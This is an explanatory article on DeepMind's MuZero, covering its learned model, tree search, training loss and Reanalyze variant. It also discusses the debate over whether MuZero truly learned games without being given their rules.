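# MuZero: superhuman play without given rules but with given rewards

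## What is MuZero, and why does it matter whether it was given the rules?

MuZero is a computer program from DeepMind, an artificial-intelligence company in London, that plays Go, chess, the Japanese board game shogi and 57 Atari 2600 video games. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) first described the program as a preprint, and *Nature* published the work in December 2020. In the three board games, MuZero matched AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program that played at a superhuman level. Its average score across the Atari games was the highest any program had reached by then.

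AlphaZero chose its moves by looking ahead, applying the rules of chess, Go or shogi to the moves it was considering. MuZero also looked ahead, but its designers gave it no rules for doing so, and it learned from experience to predict where its moves would lead. Kahn (2020), in *DeepMind unveils new details of game-mastering A.I*, a report for Fortune, relayed DeepMind's claim that this was a big step toward AI that can deal with "complicated and uncertain real-world situations". Like AlphaZero, MuZero still received the result at the end of every board game, and during Atari games it received each change in the score.

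Both facts bear on an old dispute over what we can learn from game-playing programs about machines that do other things. To follow the dispute, readers need a few terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. A single chess position can introduce them.

### The basic terms, in one chess position

Suppose a chess game begins 1.e4 e6 2.d4 d5, the French Defence. Each side has moved two pawns, Black's pawn on d5 attacks White's pawn on e4, and it is White's turn.

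The learning program, or agent, repeatedly receives an observation, here the board, and chooses an action, here one of White's 38 legal moves, such as capturing the black pawn, pushing the e-pawn past it, or defending the e-pawn by bringing a knight to c3. The environment is whatever the agent acts in and observes, in this case a chess program that keeps track of the board and acts as referee. It carries out the move and returns a new observation and a number, the reward. Training aims to maximize the total reward.

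In chess, the reward is zero until the game ends, when the environment returns +1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), which introduced AlphaZero, includes a game that AlphaZero, playing White, won against the chess program Stockfish on move 95. An agent that trained on such a game would receive 94 zeros and a single +1, with no indication of which moves had led to the win.

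The agent's policy is its probability of choosing each action in a given situation. In the French position, a policy might put 50% on the knight move, 25% on pushing the pawn and 10% on capturing, and split the remaining 15% among the other 35 moves (these figures are invented).

Value means the total future reward that the agent expects from a situation. Chess has only one reward, at the end of the game, so the value of a position is the expected result, between −1 and +1. A position has no single value, because the expected result depends on the policies of the two players who finish the game. Silver and colleagues had AlphaZero and Stockfish play 100 games from this French position. AlphaZero won 39 games and drew 11 as White, an average result of 0.78. Stockfish drew 46 and lost four as White, an average of −0.08.

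The dynamics are the way the environment's state changes after each action. In a board game, they are the part of the rules that determines what a move does. For example, if a white pawn captures a black pawn on d5, the black pawn leaves the board, the white pawn takes its square, and it is Black's turn. The rules of chess also define checkmate as a win and stalemate as a draw, and the reward comes from this second part. People usually call both parts "the rules", but much of the argument about MuZero depends on distinguishing them.

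Tree search is planning by trying out sequences of future actions and comparing their predicted results. AlphaZero uses a kind called Monte Carlo tree search, which would work roughly like this on the French position. A neural network takes in the board and produces a policy and a value. The search picks a move with a high probability under the policy, say the knight to c3, works out the resulting board, and runs the network on that board too. The next pass may follow the same move one step further, to a reply by Black, or may try a move that earlier passes explored less. Each pass adds the value it found to a running average for every move that led there. The search chooses where to go next by favouring moves with a high average, a high probability under the policy and few visits so far. After 800 passes, the number AlphaZero used in training, the program chooses its move according to how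 often the search visited each one.

Search adds a lot of strength. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* tested AlphaGo Zero, a close relative of AlphaZero that played only Go. Its network had an Elo rating of 3,055 without search, and the full program had a rating of 5,185. A 200-point gap gives the stronger player a 75% chance of winning.

Every pass of the search needs the game's dynamics to determine what board would follow from a move that nobody has made. AlphaZero used the true rules for this, but MuZero replaces them during planning with a learned model, a neural network that predicts the consequences of actions.

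The last term is self-play, in which a program produces its own training games by playing both sides. AlphaZero played about 44 million such games for chess. After each game, training moved the network's values toward the actual result and its policy toward the moves the search had favored. The improved network strengthened the search, which led to better training games. Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) traces the idea to a checkers program that Arthur Samuel wrote at IBM in the 1950s and to Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program of the 1990s. Self-play is appealing partly because the opponent is always about as strong as the learner, so small improvements immediately affect who wins.

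### From AlphaGo to MuZero

DeepMind built a series of game-playing programs, each of which needed less from its makers than the one before. The first, AlphaGo, learned to predict the moves of human experts and then improved by playing against itself. It beat the European Go champion Fan Hui in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016. AlphaGo Zero used neither human games nor the hand-designed descriptions of the board that AlphaGo had relied on. It started from random moves and, after three days of training, won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee. AlphaZero applied the method to chess and shogi as well, with a separately trained copy for each game.

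| Program | What it played | Human games | True rules for planning | Result or score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2015–16) | Go | yes | yes | yes |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Go | no | yes | yes |
| AlphaZero (2017) | Go, chess, shogi | no | yes | yes |
| MuZero (2019) | Go, chess, shogi, 57 Atari games | no | no | yes |

The last column never changes, which may be why it is easy to overlook. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2020), in *MuZero*, DeepMind's announcement of the *Nature* paper, drew a similar chart with human data, domain knowledge and known rules as the things a program might need, and MuZero needed none of them. The result of the game was not among the categories. (The table simplifies a little at the other end as well, since MuZero did receive the list of legal moves for the position actually on the board.)

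### What people infer from the game programs

The series has become the standard example in an argument that extends beyond games. It holds that a program that imitates people can't be much better than they are, but one that learns from wins and losses has no such limit. Programs that learned this way surpassed human judgement in Go, chess and shogi, so perhaps systems that learn from outcomes in other fields will surpass it there too.

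Silver and colleagues wrote in the AlphaGo Zero paper that human expert data may impose a "ceiling" on the systems that learn from it, whereas systems that learn from their own experience can in principle exceed human abilities and work where human expertise is lacking. The paper also contains the best evidence for the first half of this argument. They trained a second network of the same design to predict human moves from a database of online games. It predicted the moves of human professionals better than the self-taught network did, but it was the weaker player, and the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours of starting from nothing.

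A second comparison supports the same conclusion but is harder to interpret. AlphaGo Zero won 89 games to 11 against AlphaGo Master, which used the same learning algorithm but started from human games. But Master also kept AlphaGo's hand-designed board features, so the human games may not account for the whole difference.

The second half of the argument, which extends it from games to other problems, rests on resemblance. DeepMind's web page *AlphaZero and MuZero* describes mastering games as "only ever a proof of principle". *From GnuGo to AlphaGo Zero* (2025), an essay that uses the history of computer Go as a roadmap for other hard problems, extends the comparison to self-driving cars, robots, theorem provers and agents built on language models. It argues that these problems all have a huge space of possible solutions and are somewhat fuzzily specified, and that Go is difficult in many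 of the same ways. The comparison is sound for the size of the space but doubtful for the fuzziness, at least when it comes to deciding who has won. AlphaGo Zero's designers deliberately removed that fuzziness by training it with a scoring method that gives a definite result for any board, because the scoring that human players use can be unclear when a game stops early.

### The closed-rules objection

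Well before MuZero, a number of researchers had raised the closed-rules objection, that superhuman play is weak evidence about other tasks because games have rules that are known, complete and unchanging. Its best-known statement is probably a Quanta article from February 2018, when AlphaZero was the newest program in the series. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told the magazine that he was not sure AlphaZero's ideas would generalise readily, since games are "a very, very unusual thing". The article gives more than one independent reason for this doubt.

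A computer can simulate a game perfectly. Chelsea Finn, then a doctoral student at Berkeley who worked on robot arms, pointed out that all the famous results came from settings of this kind. Simulations of a robot arm include the basic physics but miss the details of touching a surface, so a robot that has to screw on a bottle cap needs practice in the real world. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, said that a learned model, which only estimates its surroundings, is very different from "a true perfect model", especially where the reality is complex. His distinction now seems to anticipate MuZero, which plans with a learned model.

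The other complaint is that games have a simple goal. Quanta Magazine observes that even StarCraft II, a war game with hidden information and thousands of moves, comes down to destroying the enemy: "In games, you can win." A self-driving car has to deliver its passenger promptly, obey the law and give proper weight to human life, and somebody must turn all of that into a quantity for the program to maximise. Domingos called this skill one of the things that separate a great machine-learning researcher from an average one. His example of failure was Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016 with the objective of engaging people. Tay posted racist insults, which were very engaging, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day.

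(The article also raises hidden information, which chess and Go lack. Poker programs had already reached superhuman play in spite of it, and MuZero's designers did not take it up directly.)

Other critics of the time divide along similar lines. *Deep Learning* (Marcus, 2018), a survey of the weaknesses of neural networks, argued that they work best in highly stable worlds such as Go, with its "unvarying rules", and less well in politics or economics, where conditions keep changing. It cited Google Flu Trends, which predicted influenza well at first and then missed the peak of the 2013 season. Such changes could cause problems even for a program that knew the rules of today's world perfectly.

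Lake and colleagues (2016) made a related point about Go in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*. Human players adapt readily to variants of the game, but AlphaGo could not. Cutting a hole in the board changes the game's dynamics, while First Capture Go changes only the winning condition, so that the first player to capture a stone wins.

Hal Daumé III (2016), a researcher in language processing, clearly separated the two complaints in a blog post, *Whence your reward function?* He noted that people usually object to games because a program can practise on ten million frames of a simulated video game, while a robot cannot collect experience at that rate. He agreed that this was an issue but thought the reward was a more substantial one. Video games come with a well-defined reward, and because their makers want them to be fun, the reward usually arrives often and in small amounts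 that point the player in the right direction. He doubted that either would be true in the real world. He and his colleagues had once invented a reward for simultaneous interpretation, and six months later they noticed a very simple way to score well on it without interpreting well.

Daumé expected learning to become much harder if a game gave only +1 or −1 at the end, but within a year AlphaGo Zero had learned Go from random play with that reward. This result doesn't answer his question about where the reward comes from, since in Go it always came from the scoring rule.

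Even enthusiasts tended to concede the critics' point. When DeepMind's researchers suggested that their methods might help with protein folding, Quanta Magazine explained how by pointing to Foldit, an online game that scores human players on the stability of the proteins they fold. Turning a problem into a game in this way means supplying both a simulator and a score.

MuZero somewhat weakens the complaint about simulators. It planned with a learned, estimated model, the kind Bengio had contrasted with a perfect model, and matched a program that had a perfect one. The wins, losses and points still came from the environment, as they had for AlphaGo, so the second complaint remains open.

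## How does MuZero plan without being given the rules?

MuZero's neural network turns the present situation into a long list of numbers, called the hidden state. It then uses that list and a possible move to produce another list, which represents the situation after the move. The search gets a policy and a value from each list without ever producing a board, whereas AlphaZero's search gets them from boards.

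### The three functions

Schrittwieser and colleagues divide the network into three functions and train them together:

$$s^0 = h(o_1,\dots,o_t)$$

$$r^k,\, s^k = g(s^{k-1}, a^k)$$

$$\mathbf{p}^k,\, v^k = f(s^k)$$

The representation function $h$ takes the observations up to the present time $t$ and outputs the first hidden state, $s^0$. The dynamics function $g$ takes a hidden state and an action $a$, and outputs a predicted reward $r$ and the next hidden state. The prediction function $f$ takes a hidden state and outputs a policy $\mathbf{p}$ and a value $v$. The superscript $k$ in $s^k$ counts imagined actions, so $s^3$ represents the situation three imagined actions from now. Observations enter only once, through $h$, and after that $g$ can run on its own output for as many steps as the search requires.

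| | Go | Atari |
|---|---|---|
| $h$ takes in | the last 8 board positions | the last 32 screens (96 × 96 pixels, in color) and the 32 actions that led to them |
| $h$ puts out | a hidden state of 256 grids, each 19 × 19 | a hidden state of 256 grids, each 6 × 6 |
| $g$ takes in | a hidden state and a 19 × 19 grid that marks the point played | a hidden state and one of 18 joystick actions |
| $g$ puts out | the next hidden state (the reward plays no part here) | the next hidden state and the predicted change in score |
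| $f$ puts out | 362 probabilities (361 points and a pass) and the expected result | 18 probabilities and the expected future score |

The Atari input includes past actions because pushing a joystick, unlike placing a stone in Go, may have no visible effect on the screen. For chess, the input includes the last 100 positions, since some draws depend on what happened many moves earlier.

In Atari, the hidden state is a compressed version of the observation, with about 9,000 numbers in place of 1.2 million. In Go, it is about 15 times larger than the input. When a reader building his own version assumed that the hidden state had to be smaller than the input, Schrittwieser replied in the comments to his blog post *MuZero Intuition* (2020) that DeepMind used 256 grids.

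A capture in Go shows how MuZero's planning differs from applying the rules. Suppose White plays a stone that surrounds three black stones. In AlphaZero, ordinary code removes the three stones and passes the new board to the network. MuZero's search has no such code. Its function $g$ takes the hidden state and White's move and returns a new hidden state of 92,416 numbers. From these numbers, $f$ must be able to produce a good policy for Black's reply and a good estimate of who will win. The numbers don't have to represent the board with three stones missing, although they might.

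For a given hidden state and action, $g$ always returns the same prediction. This suits Go, where a move has one result, but not backgammon, where the next choice depends on the dice. A later DeepMind program, Stochastic MuZero, therefore splits each step into two. In *Pseudocode for Stochastic MuZero* (Mononofu, 2022), one function predicts the situation immediately after the player's action, and another predicts what follows from a particular chance outcome. The search samples these outcomes using the probabilities that the network predicts.

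### One pass of the search

The search builds a tree in which each node is a hidden state and each branch is an action. For every branch it stores the number of visits $N$, the average value $Q$ over those visits, and the prior $P$, which is the policy's probability for the action. It also stores the predicted reward and the next hidden state, so it runs $g$ only once per branch. MuZero makes 800 passes per move in board games, as AlphaZero does, and 50 in Atari, which has far fewer actions.

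A pass starts at the root, the hidden state for the actual present situation. At each node it takes the action with the highest score under a formula called pUCT:

$$\text{score}(s,a) = \bar{Q}(s,a) + c \cdot P(s,a) \cdot \frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Here $\bar{Q}$ is the action's average value, rescaled to between 0 and 1, and the sum is the total number of visits to all actions at this node. Everything after the plus sign is a bonus for actions with a high prior and few visits. An action's bonus grows slowly as the search visits other actions and shrinks quickly as it visits that action. The policy therefore strongly influences the early passes, and the values matter more as the search collects them.

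The factor $c$ is nearly constant. Its full form is

$$c = 1.25 + \log\frac{\sum_b N(s,b) + 19{,}653}{19{,}652}$$

and after 800 visits it has only risen to 1.29.

The pass continues down the tree until it takes an action that no earlier pass has taken from that node. It then runs $g$ once, to get a reward and a new hidden state, and $f$ once, to get a policy and a value. This is the expansion of the tree. The new hidden state becomes a node, and the policy supplies the priors for the actions that lead out of it. Since each pass runs $g$ and $f$ at most once, the search costs about as much as AlphaZero's. (The environment's list of legal moves restricts the choice only at the root.)

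Next comes the backup, which carries the new information up the tree. A discount $\gamma$, a number no greater than 1, makes later rewards count for less: a reward that arrives one step later is worth $\gamma$ times as much, and one that arrives two steps later $\gamma^2$ times as much. If the pass ended $l$ actions below the root with a value of $v^l$, the backup starts from $G^l = v^l$ and works toward the root:

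$$G^{k-1} = r^k + \gamma\, G^k$$

At each step it adds the reward of the action that it is passing back over. The result is one new estimate for each branch on the path, and the search includes it in that branch's average:

$$Q \leftarrow \frac{N \cdot Q + G^{k-1}}{N+1}, \qquad N \leftarrow N+1$$

In board games the discount is 1 and no rewards arrive before the end, so the search passes the value at the bottom of the tree up to the top unchanged, except for its sign. The sign flips at positions where the other player is to move, because the search has to choose moves for both players and what is good for one is bad for the other.

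The rescaling deals with a problem that AlphaZero never had. The bonus in the pUCT formula is usually a number around 1 or below. That works well alongside a chess value between −1 and 1, but Atari games keep score in very different ways. Schrittwieser mentions in the same comments that the highest possible total is 21 in Pong and over a million in Atlantis. Added to values in the thousands, the bonus would make no difference, and the search would follow whichever action looked best first. MuZero's designers could have entered the maximum score of each game by hand, but this would have required prior knowledge of the games. MuZero instead uses the smallest and largest values that have appeared in the search tree so far:

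$$\bar{Q} = \frac{Q - Q_{\min}}{Q_{\max} - Q_{\min}}$$

### A worked example

Suppose that the discount is 0.9 and the agent has two actions, A and B. The model predicts that A brings a reward of 1 and leads to a situation with a value of 2. It predicts that B brings no reward but leads to a situation with a value of 4. The estimates are

$$Q(A) = 1 + 0.9 \times 2 = 2.8, \qquad Q(B) = 0 + 0.9 \times 4 = 3.6$$

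The policy prefers A, with priors of 0.7 and 0.3, and the search has visited each action once.

Rescaling comes first. The smallest value in the tree is 2.8 and the largest is 3.6, so A gets 0 and B gets 1. For the bonus, the two visits in total give $\sqrt{2}$ on top, and the one visit to each action gives 2 underneath. With $c$ at about 1.25, the scores are

$$\text{score}(A) = 0 + 1.25 \times 0.7 \times \frac{\sqrt{2}}{2} \approx 0.62$$

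$$\text{score}(B) = 1 + 1.25 \times 0.3 \times \frac{\sqrt{2}}{2} \approx 1.27$$

The next pass picks B, even though the policy gave it less than half the probability of A. Because of the rescaling, the scores would be the same if every reward and value were a hundred times larger. But in a small tree, rescaling exaggerates small differences. If B were worth 2.81 instead of 3.6, it would still get 1 and A would still get 0. This exaggeration fades as the tree grows and the range of values widens.

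Now suppose the pass goes one action further, and the most promising action from the situation after B brings a reward of 1 and leads to a situation with a value of 1. The backup computes $1 + 0.9 \times 1 = 1.9$ for the situation after B, and then $0 + 0.9 \times 1.9 = 1.71$ for B. The average for B falls to $(3.6 + 1.71)/2 \approx 2.66$, below the 2.8 of A. Since A now has the higher value, the higher prior and the fewer visits, the search returns to A.

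The preprint's equations for the backup differ from this because they start the sum of rewards one step too late, leaving out the reward for the action itself. Taken literally, they make A worth 2 and B worth 4. An immediate reward would then have no effect on the choice, and the search would still rate A at 2 even if it brought a reward of 1,000.

The pseudocode that accompanied the preprint includes the missing reward. In the copy that GitHub user ipsec posted as *MuZero pseudocode*, an action's score uses its reward plus the discounted value of the next node, and the backup adds each node's reward before moving up to its parent. The formula in *MuZero Intuition* also includes the reward, so the error seems to be in the indices of the printed equations, not in the program.

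A smaller difference does affect the example. The pseudocode takes its minimum and maximum over the nodes' values before adding the rewards, which gives a range of 2 to 4 if the root's value lies in between. It also counts the first evaluation of the root as a visit. Under these conventions A scores 1.16 and B scores 1.12, so the next pass would go to A. The extra visit is useful because, with no visits, the printed formula gives every action a bonus of zero and the priors can't break the tie. Google Research's *MuZero Core* (2024), an implementation based partly on the pseudocode, keeps the extra visit but includes the rewards when it computes the range. The choice probably matters little over hundreds of passes, though it can change any single pass.

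### From search to action

Like AlphaZero, MuZero chooses its action by the number of visits rather than by the highest average value, because a high average may come from one lucky estimate. An action with many visits has kept a good score as the search explored it further.

In the pseudocode for self-play in board games, MuZero picks each of the first 30 moves at random in proportion to the visits, then always plays the most visited move. In Atari it picks at random throughout each game, but the choice becomes less random during training because the visit counts are raised to higher powers. Suppose 50 passes divide into 30 for B and 20 for A. B has a 60% chance in the first half of training, 69% in the next quarter, when the power is 2, and 84% in the last quarter, when it is 4. The search also mixes random noise into the priors at the root, so that it sometimes examines actions that the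 policy would ignore.

The environment then carries out the chosen action and returns a real observation and reward. MuZero discards the imagined situations, runs $h$ on the new observation and searches again. Errors in $g$ can therefore distort a single search, but they don't accumulate from one real move to the next.

### How training compares predictions with real play

At the start of training, $g$ doesn't yet make the sensible predictions that the example has assumed so far. The initial network in the pseudocode gives every action the same probability and every situation a value of 0, so the first games are close to random. Copies of the program play continuously with the latest version of the network. For each game, they save the observations, actions and rewards, along with the search's visit counts and value for each situation.

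Training picks a moment $t$ from a stored game. It runs $h$ on the observations up to that moment, then runs $g$ five times, using the next five actions the agent took. After each step, $f$ produces a policy and a value. The model isn't given the five observations that followed, but training can compare its outputs with the record of the game.

Suppose that in a stored game of Ms. Pac-Man, the next five actions earned 10, 10, 0, 10 and 50 points. The first run of $g$ should then predict a reward of 10, and the fifth should predict 50, using only the original screens and the five joystick actions. For that to be possible, the hidden state has to contain some information about where the large pellet is and how far Ms. Pac-Man has moved.

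The loss is a number that measures how wrong the predictions are, and training adjusts the network to reduce it:

$$\text{loss} = \sum_{k=0}^{5} \Big[\, l^p(\mathbf{p}^k, \boldsymbol{\pi}_{t+k}) + l^v(v^k, z_{t+k}) + l^r(r^k, u_{t+k}) \Big] + \lambda \lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The symbol $\theta$ stands for all the weights of the network, and the last term discourages large weights. Each of the other terms compares a target with a prediction:

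- $l^r$ compares the reward $u$ that the environment returned with the predicted reward $r$. It applies from $k = 1$, since at $k = 0$ the model has not yet taken an imagined action.
- $l^v$ compares a value target $z$ with the predicted value $v$.
- $l^p$ compares the share of visits that the search gave each action, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, with the predicted policy $\mathbf{p}$.

In a board game, the value target is simply the final result:

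$$z_t = u_T$$

Here $T$ is the last step, and $u_T$ is +1, 0 or −1. Every position from a game that White won has the same result as its target, even positions where White was losing. These errors average out over millions of games, because positions that are good for White appear more often in games that White wins.

An Atari game can last for half an hour, so waiting for the end would give a very noisy target. MuZero adds up the next ten rewards and fills in the rest with the value that the search found ten steps later, $\nu_{t+10}$:

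$$z_t = u_{t+1} + \gamma u_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{9} u_{t+10} + \gamma^{10} \nu_{t+10}$$

The discount for Atari is 0.997 per step, so the search value in the last term, ten steps ahead, is weighted at 97%. A reward loses half its weight after about 230 steps, or 15 seconds of play. Much of the target often comes from the program's own estimate, which makes the target more stable but can also make it systematically wrong. The ten observed rewards keep correcting that estimate.

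In board games, MuZero uses the squared error as the loss for the value. If the network predicts 0.5 in a game that the player won, the loss is $(1 - 0.5)^2 = 0.25$. For the policy, MuZero uses the cross-entropy, $-\sum_a \pi(a)\log p(a)$, which is smallest when the predicted probabilities $p(a)$ equal the search's shares of visits $\pi(a)$. If the search split its visits 60 to 40 between two moves and the network predicted 70 to 30, the cross-entropy would be 0.696, against a minimum of 0.673.

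Atari rewards and values need another adjustment because of their range. MuZero first shrinks large numbers with a function that behaves roughly like a square root, so that 10,000 becomes about 109. It then represents the shrunken number as probabilities on the whole numbers from −300 to 300, so that 3.7 becomes a probability of 0.3 on 3 and 0.7 on 4. The network learns to match these probabilities by minimizing cross-entropy. According to *MuZero Intuition*, this keeps the size of the corrections independent of the size of the scores, which makes learning much more robust.

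The corrections pass through all three functions. If the value at the fifth step is wrong, the error could come from $f$, any of the five runs of $g$, or $h$, and training adjusts each function according to how much it contributed. This is how $g$ learns the game's dynamics without being taught them directly. If $g$ ignored captures in Go, it would soon produce hidden states from which $f$ could not predict the winner, and training would adjust $g$ to account for captures.

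### What the loss leaves out

MuZero's loss is unusual in that no term compares a predicted board or screen with the actual next one. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) gives a general template for programs that learn a model of their surroundings. One of the template's four parts, which MuZero lacks, is a decoder that reconstructs the observation from the hidden state.

A model that must predict every pixel of an Atari screen has to get the scenery right as well as the enemies. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) points out that this takes a large network and uses much of its capacity on details irrelevant to the task. MuZero doesn't predict pixels, so it can ignore a flashing background without penalty. It aims for value equivalence, which means getting the values right even if the model gets other things wrong.

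The argument against training MuZero without predicting observations is that observations contain a lot of information. A single Atari screen has more than 27,000 numbers that a model could learn to predict, and they arrive whether or not the agent scores. MuZero instead learns from one reward, one value target and one set of visit counts per step.

Schrittwieser and colleagues drop the reward term $l^r$ for Go, chess and shogi, where every reward before the end of the game is zero. MuZero still learns from reward in these games, because the result of the game is the value target for every position. The search relies on predicted values to identify winning lines of play.

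That leaves the visit counts, which come from MuZero's own search. One reader of the blog post asked whether it made sense to train the policy on the network's own output. Schrittwieser agreed that the network was involved on both sides of the comparison, but explained that the search combines many value estimates to produce a better policy than the one it started with. Training then moves the network's policy toward the better one. This works only if the values are at least roughly right, which depends on the results and scores that the environment returns. If the values were unrelated to winning, the search could just as easily make the policy worse.

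An experiment on Ms. Pac-Man suggests that search contributes a lot to learning as well as to choosing moves. Schrittwieser and colleagues kept the network size and amount of training the same but replaced MuZero's loss with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action without search. The altered program learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. The result comes from only one game, but it fits their explanation that visit counts give the network a clearer signal than Q-learning's targets do.

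Earlier programs had also used models that predict only what planning needs. The predictron, a DeepMind program from 2017, learned an abstract model that predicted values but had no actions to choose between. Value prediction networks, from the same year, added actions and a simple search, and Schrittwieser and colleagues describe them as perhaps the closest precursor of MuZero. But these networks did not predict a policy, so only values guided their search. In Go, which has 362 possible moves at every step, a search without a policy would waste most of its passes on moves no sensible player would consider.

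### Reanalyze

Ordinary training makes poor use of its data. When MuZero trains on a stored game, the visit counts saved with it may come from searches that used an older version of the network. In the Atari runs, MuZero also used 20 billion screen frames for each game and drew an average of only one training sample for every ten stored situations.

A variant called MuZero Reanalyze goes back to stored games and runs the search again with the latest network. This gives old situations new visit counts, which are usually better than the original ones, and the policy learns from them. The new counts supplied the policy target in 80% of the updates. A recent copy of the network also supplied a new estimate for the last term of the value target, which was now taken five steps ahead instead of ten. With these changes MuZero could draw 20 times as many samples from each situation, and it trained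 on 200 million frames per game, a hundredth of the usual amount. Reanalyzing takes more computation, because every re-run is a full search.

*Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model* (2021) extended MuZero to MuZero Unplugged, which can learn entirely from a fixed collection of past experience. This is useful where acting is expensive or dangerous and records of good behavior already exist.

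Reanalyze can replace the visit counts and search values because MuZero computed them, but it can't replace the observations, actions or rewards. To find out what reward a different action would have brought, someone would have to return the environment to its earlier state and try that action.

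## What was MuZero still given?

In DeepMind's announcement, Schrittwieser and colleagues claimed that MuZero mastered its games "without needing to be told the rules". This puzzled many readers, because MuZero learned the board games by playing against itself, and it is hard to see how anyone could play a game without its rules. In *New DeepMind paper*, a chess forum thread that GregNeto opened in 2019, Jouni Uski called this impossible. In 2022, a reader on Wikipedia's *Talk:MuZero* page called a similar claim "nonsensical", arguing that people can play many different games with chess pieces, so self-play means little unless the program knows which game it is playing.

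A separate program, the environment, ran every board game MuZero played and enforced the complete rules. MuZero planned without most of those rules.

### What the referee does

In the pseudocode for Stochastic MuZero that Mononofu posted, the environment (the program that runs the game) has six functions: it carries out an action, returns the observation, lists the legal moves, tracks whose turn it is, checks whether the game is over, and returns the reward. In a self-play game of chess, the environment sets up the pieces and gives MuZero the board and White's 20 legal moves. MuZero searches with its learned model and picks one. The environment makes the move and returns the new position with Black's legal moves, and MuZero uses the same network to search for Black's move. This continues until the environment detects checkmate or a draw and returns the result.

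AlphaZero also had a referee, but its search needed the rules for imagined positions too, up to 80,000 of them in a game of 100 moves. MuZero needs the rules only for the 100 moves actually played. A human arbiter with a chessboard could in principle referee for MuZero, but for AlphaZero the arbiter would also have to set up hundreds of imagined positions before every move.

The environment also determines which game MuZero is playing, because it assigns the +1 reward. If the checkmated player received the +1, MuZero would practice with the same pieces and moves but learn to get checkmated.

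### The three uses of the rules in AlphaZero's search

Schrittwieser and colleagues list three ways AlphaZero's search used the rules: to compute the position after each simulated move, to find the legal moves there, and to detect the end of the game. MuZero replaced all three with its learned model, the first through the dynamics function $g$.

AlphaZero's search considered only legal moves at every position in the tree. It masked the illegal ones, which means it set their probabilities to zero and scaled up the rest. If a network put 50% on one legal move, 30% on another and 20% on illegal moves, masking would change the first two to 62.5% and 37.5%. MuZero masks only at the root, where the game environment can supply a list of legal moves. Deeper in the tree, its search can consider any action the program can express, including moves that would be impossible in a real game.

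Illegal moves below the root could easily ruin a search. If the model allowed Black an illegal capture of White's queen, White might avoid a good move. The problem is worst at the start of training, when the policy is uniform. MuZero's encoding of chess has 4,672 possible actions, of which usually only 30 to 40 are legal, so over 99% of the actions below the root are illegal.

The search still works because the policy learns to avoid illegal moves. The search never visits an illegal move at the root, so in the pseudocode that ipsec posted, illegal moves get a zero share of the stored visit counts. Training moves the policy toward those shares. If the network puts 40% of its probability on illegal moves and divides the rest in proportion to the visit counts, its cross-entropy is about 0.51 above its minimum, and training reduces that excess. Schrittwieser and colleagues say that the network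 rapidly learns not to predict actions that never occur in its games.

The end of the game works differently again. AlphaZero stopped at checkmate and used the actual result in place of the network's value. MuZero's search has no test for checkmate, so it can continue past the end and try further moves in a game that is already over. To make this harmless, training treats a finished game as an "absorbing state", one that no further action can change. After White has won, the network should go on predicting a win for White, however many moves the search adds. (The pseudocode does the accounting differently. It treats the win as a reward for the last move and gives the situation after it a value of 0.)

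*Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) examined these extra positions in Gomoku, where a player wins by placing five stones in a row. These positions made up a larger share of the search tree when the search ran for more passes and near the end of the game, when few valid moves remained, but MuZero maintained its performance.

### Does the list of legal moves amount to the rules?

In the forum thread, Christopher Whittington and Daniel Shawul argued about root masking. Whittington wrote that it was "not quite true" that MuZero didn't get the rules, since it received the legal moves at every real position and therefore only ever played legal games. Shawul replied that the list was there to ensure proper play and that the program didn't need it. He pointed out that a shogi player who makes an illegal move loses at once, so DeepMind could have let MuZero make illegal moves and lose.

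Whittington seems closer to the truth about the program DeepMind built. A chess player could reconstruct much of the rulebook from enough of these lists of legal moves, because they reflect how each piece moves and rules such as the ban on leaving one's king in check. The lists also shape what the network learns, because they determine which moves have zero visits. But they don't include the effects of a move. Castling, for example, is listed as a king's move of two squares, and MuZero can learn only from the boards that follow that the rook moves too.

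Shawul's version would probably work in principle, but it would make the start of training much harder. The opening position in shogi has 30 legal moves, and MuZero's encoding has 11,259 actions, so a random player would make a legal first move about once in 375 games. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, found that masking becomes more important as the number of invalid actions grows. They studied a different family of learning methods, which adjust the policy directly from rewards, but the difficulty is similar. The environment would still contain the rule against illegal moves, but MuZero would learn about it from losses instead of from a list.

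The Atari games provide some support for Shawul's view. The console accepts every joystick action at any time, even if the action does nothing, so there are no illegal actions to mask. MuZero learned these games without the help of masking, although it had only 18 actions to choose from.

Press reports sometimes blurred the difference between the two kinds of game. According to IEEE Spectrum's *DeepMind's New AI Masters Games Without Even Being Taught the Rules*, MuZero tries one action after another, "learning what the rules allow". But in chess, Go and shogi, MuZero never tried a forbidden move on the real board.

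### What people built into the program

MuZero's designers also chose the set of actions for each game, and the actions they chose for chess contain a lot of knowledge about the game. *CS 181V* (Rhodes, 2020), a set of university lecture slides, divides the 73 kinds of move that AlphaZero could make from each square into 56 straight-line moves (eight directions and up to seven squares), eight knight's moves, and nine ways to promote a pawn to something other than a queen. Multiplying 73 by the 64 squares gives 4,672, the number of chess actions in MuZero's pseudocode.

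MuZero therefore didn't have to discover that chess moves follow straight lines or the knight's L-shape. Whittington suggested that its search could try moving a king from h1 to d8, but that move fits neither pattern and seems to be impossible even in the search. MuZero did have to learn to rule out illegal moves that fit the patterns, such as a rook moving diagonally or a bishop passing through other pieces.

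People also chose how to represent the observations. For AlphaZero, they divided the chessboard into separate 8 × 8 grids for white pawns, black pawns, white rooks and so on, and MuZero's input follows a similar scheme, so the network never had to learn to tell a bishop from a pawn by its shape. In Atari it had to learn something similar, because it received the colors of the pixels with no labels for the objects on the screen.

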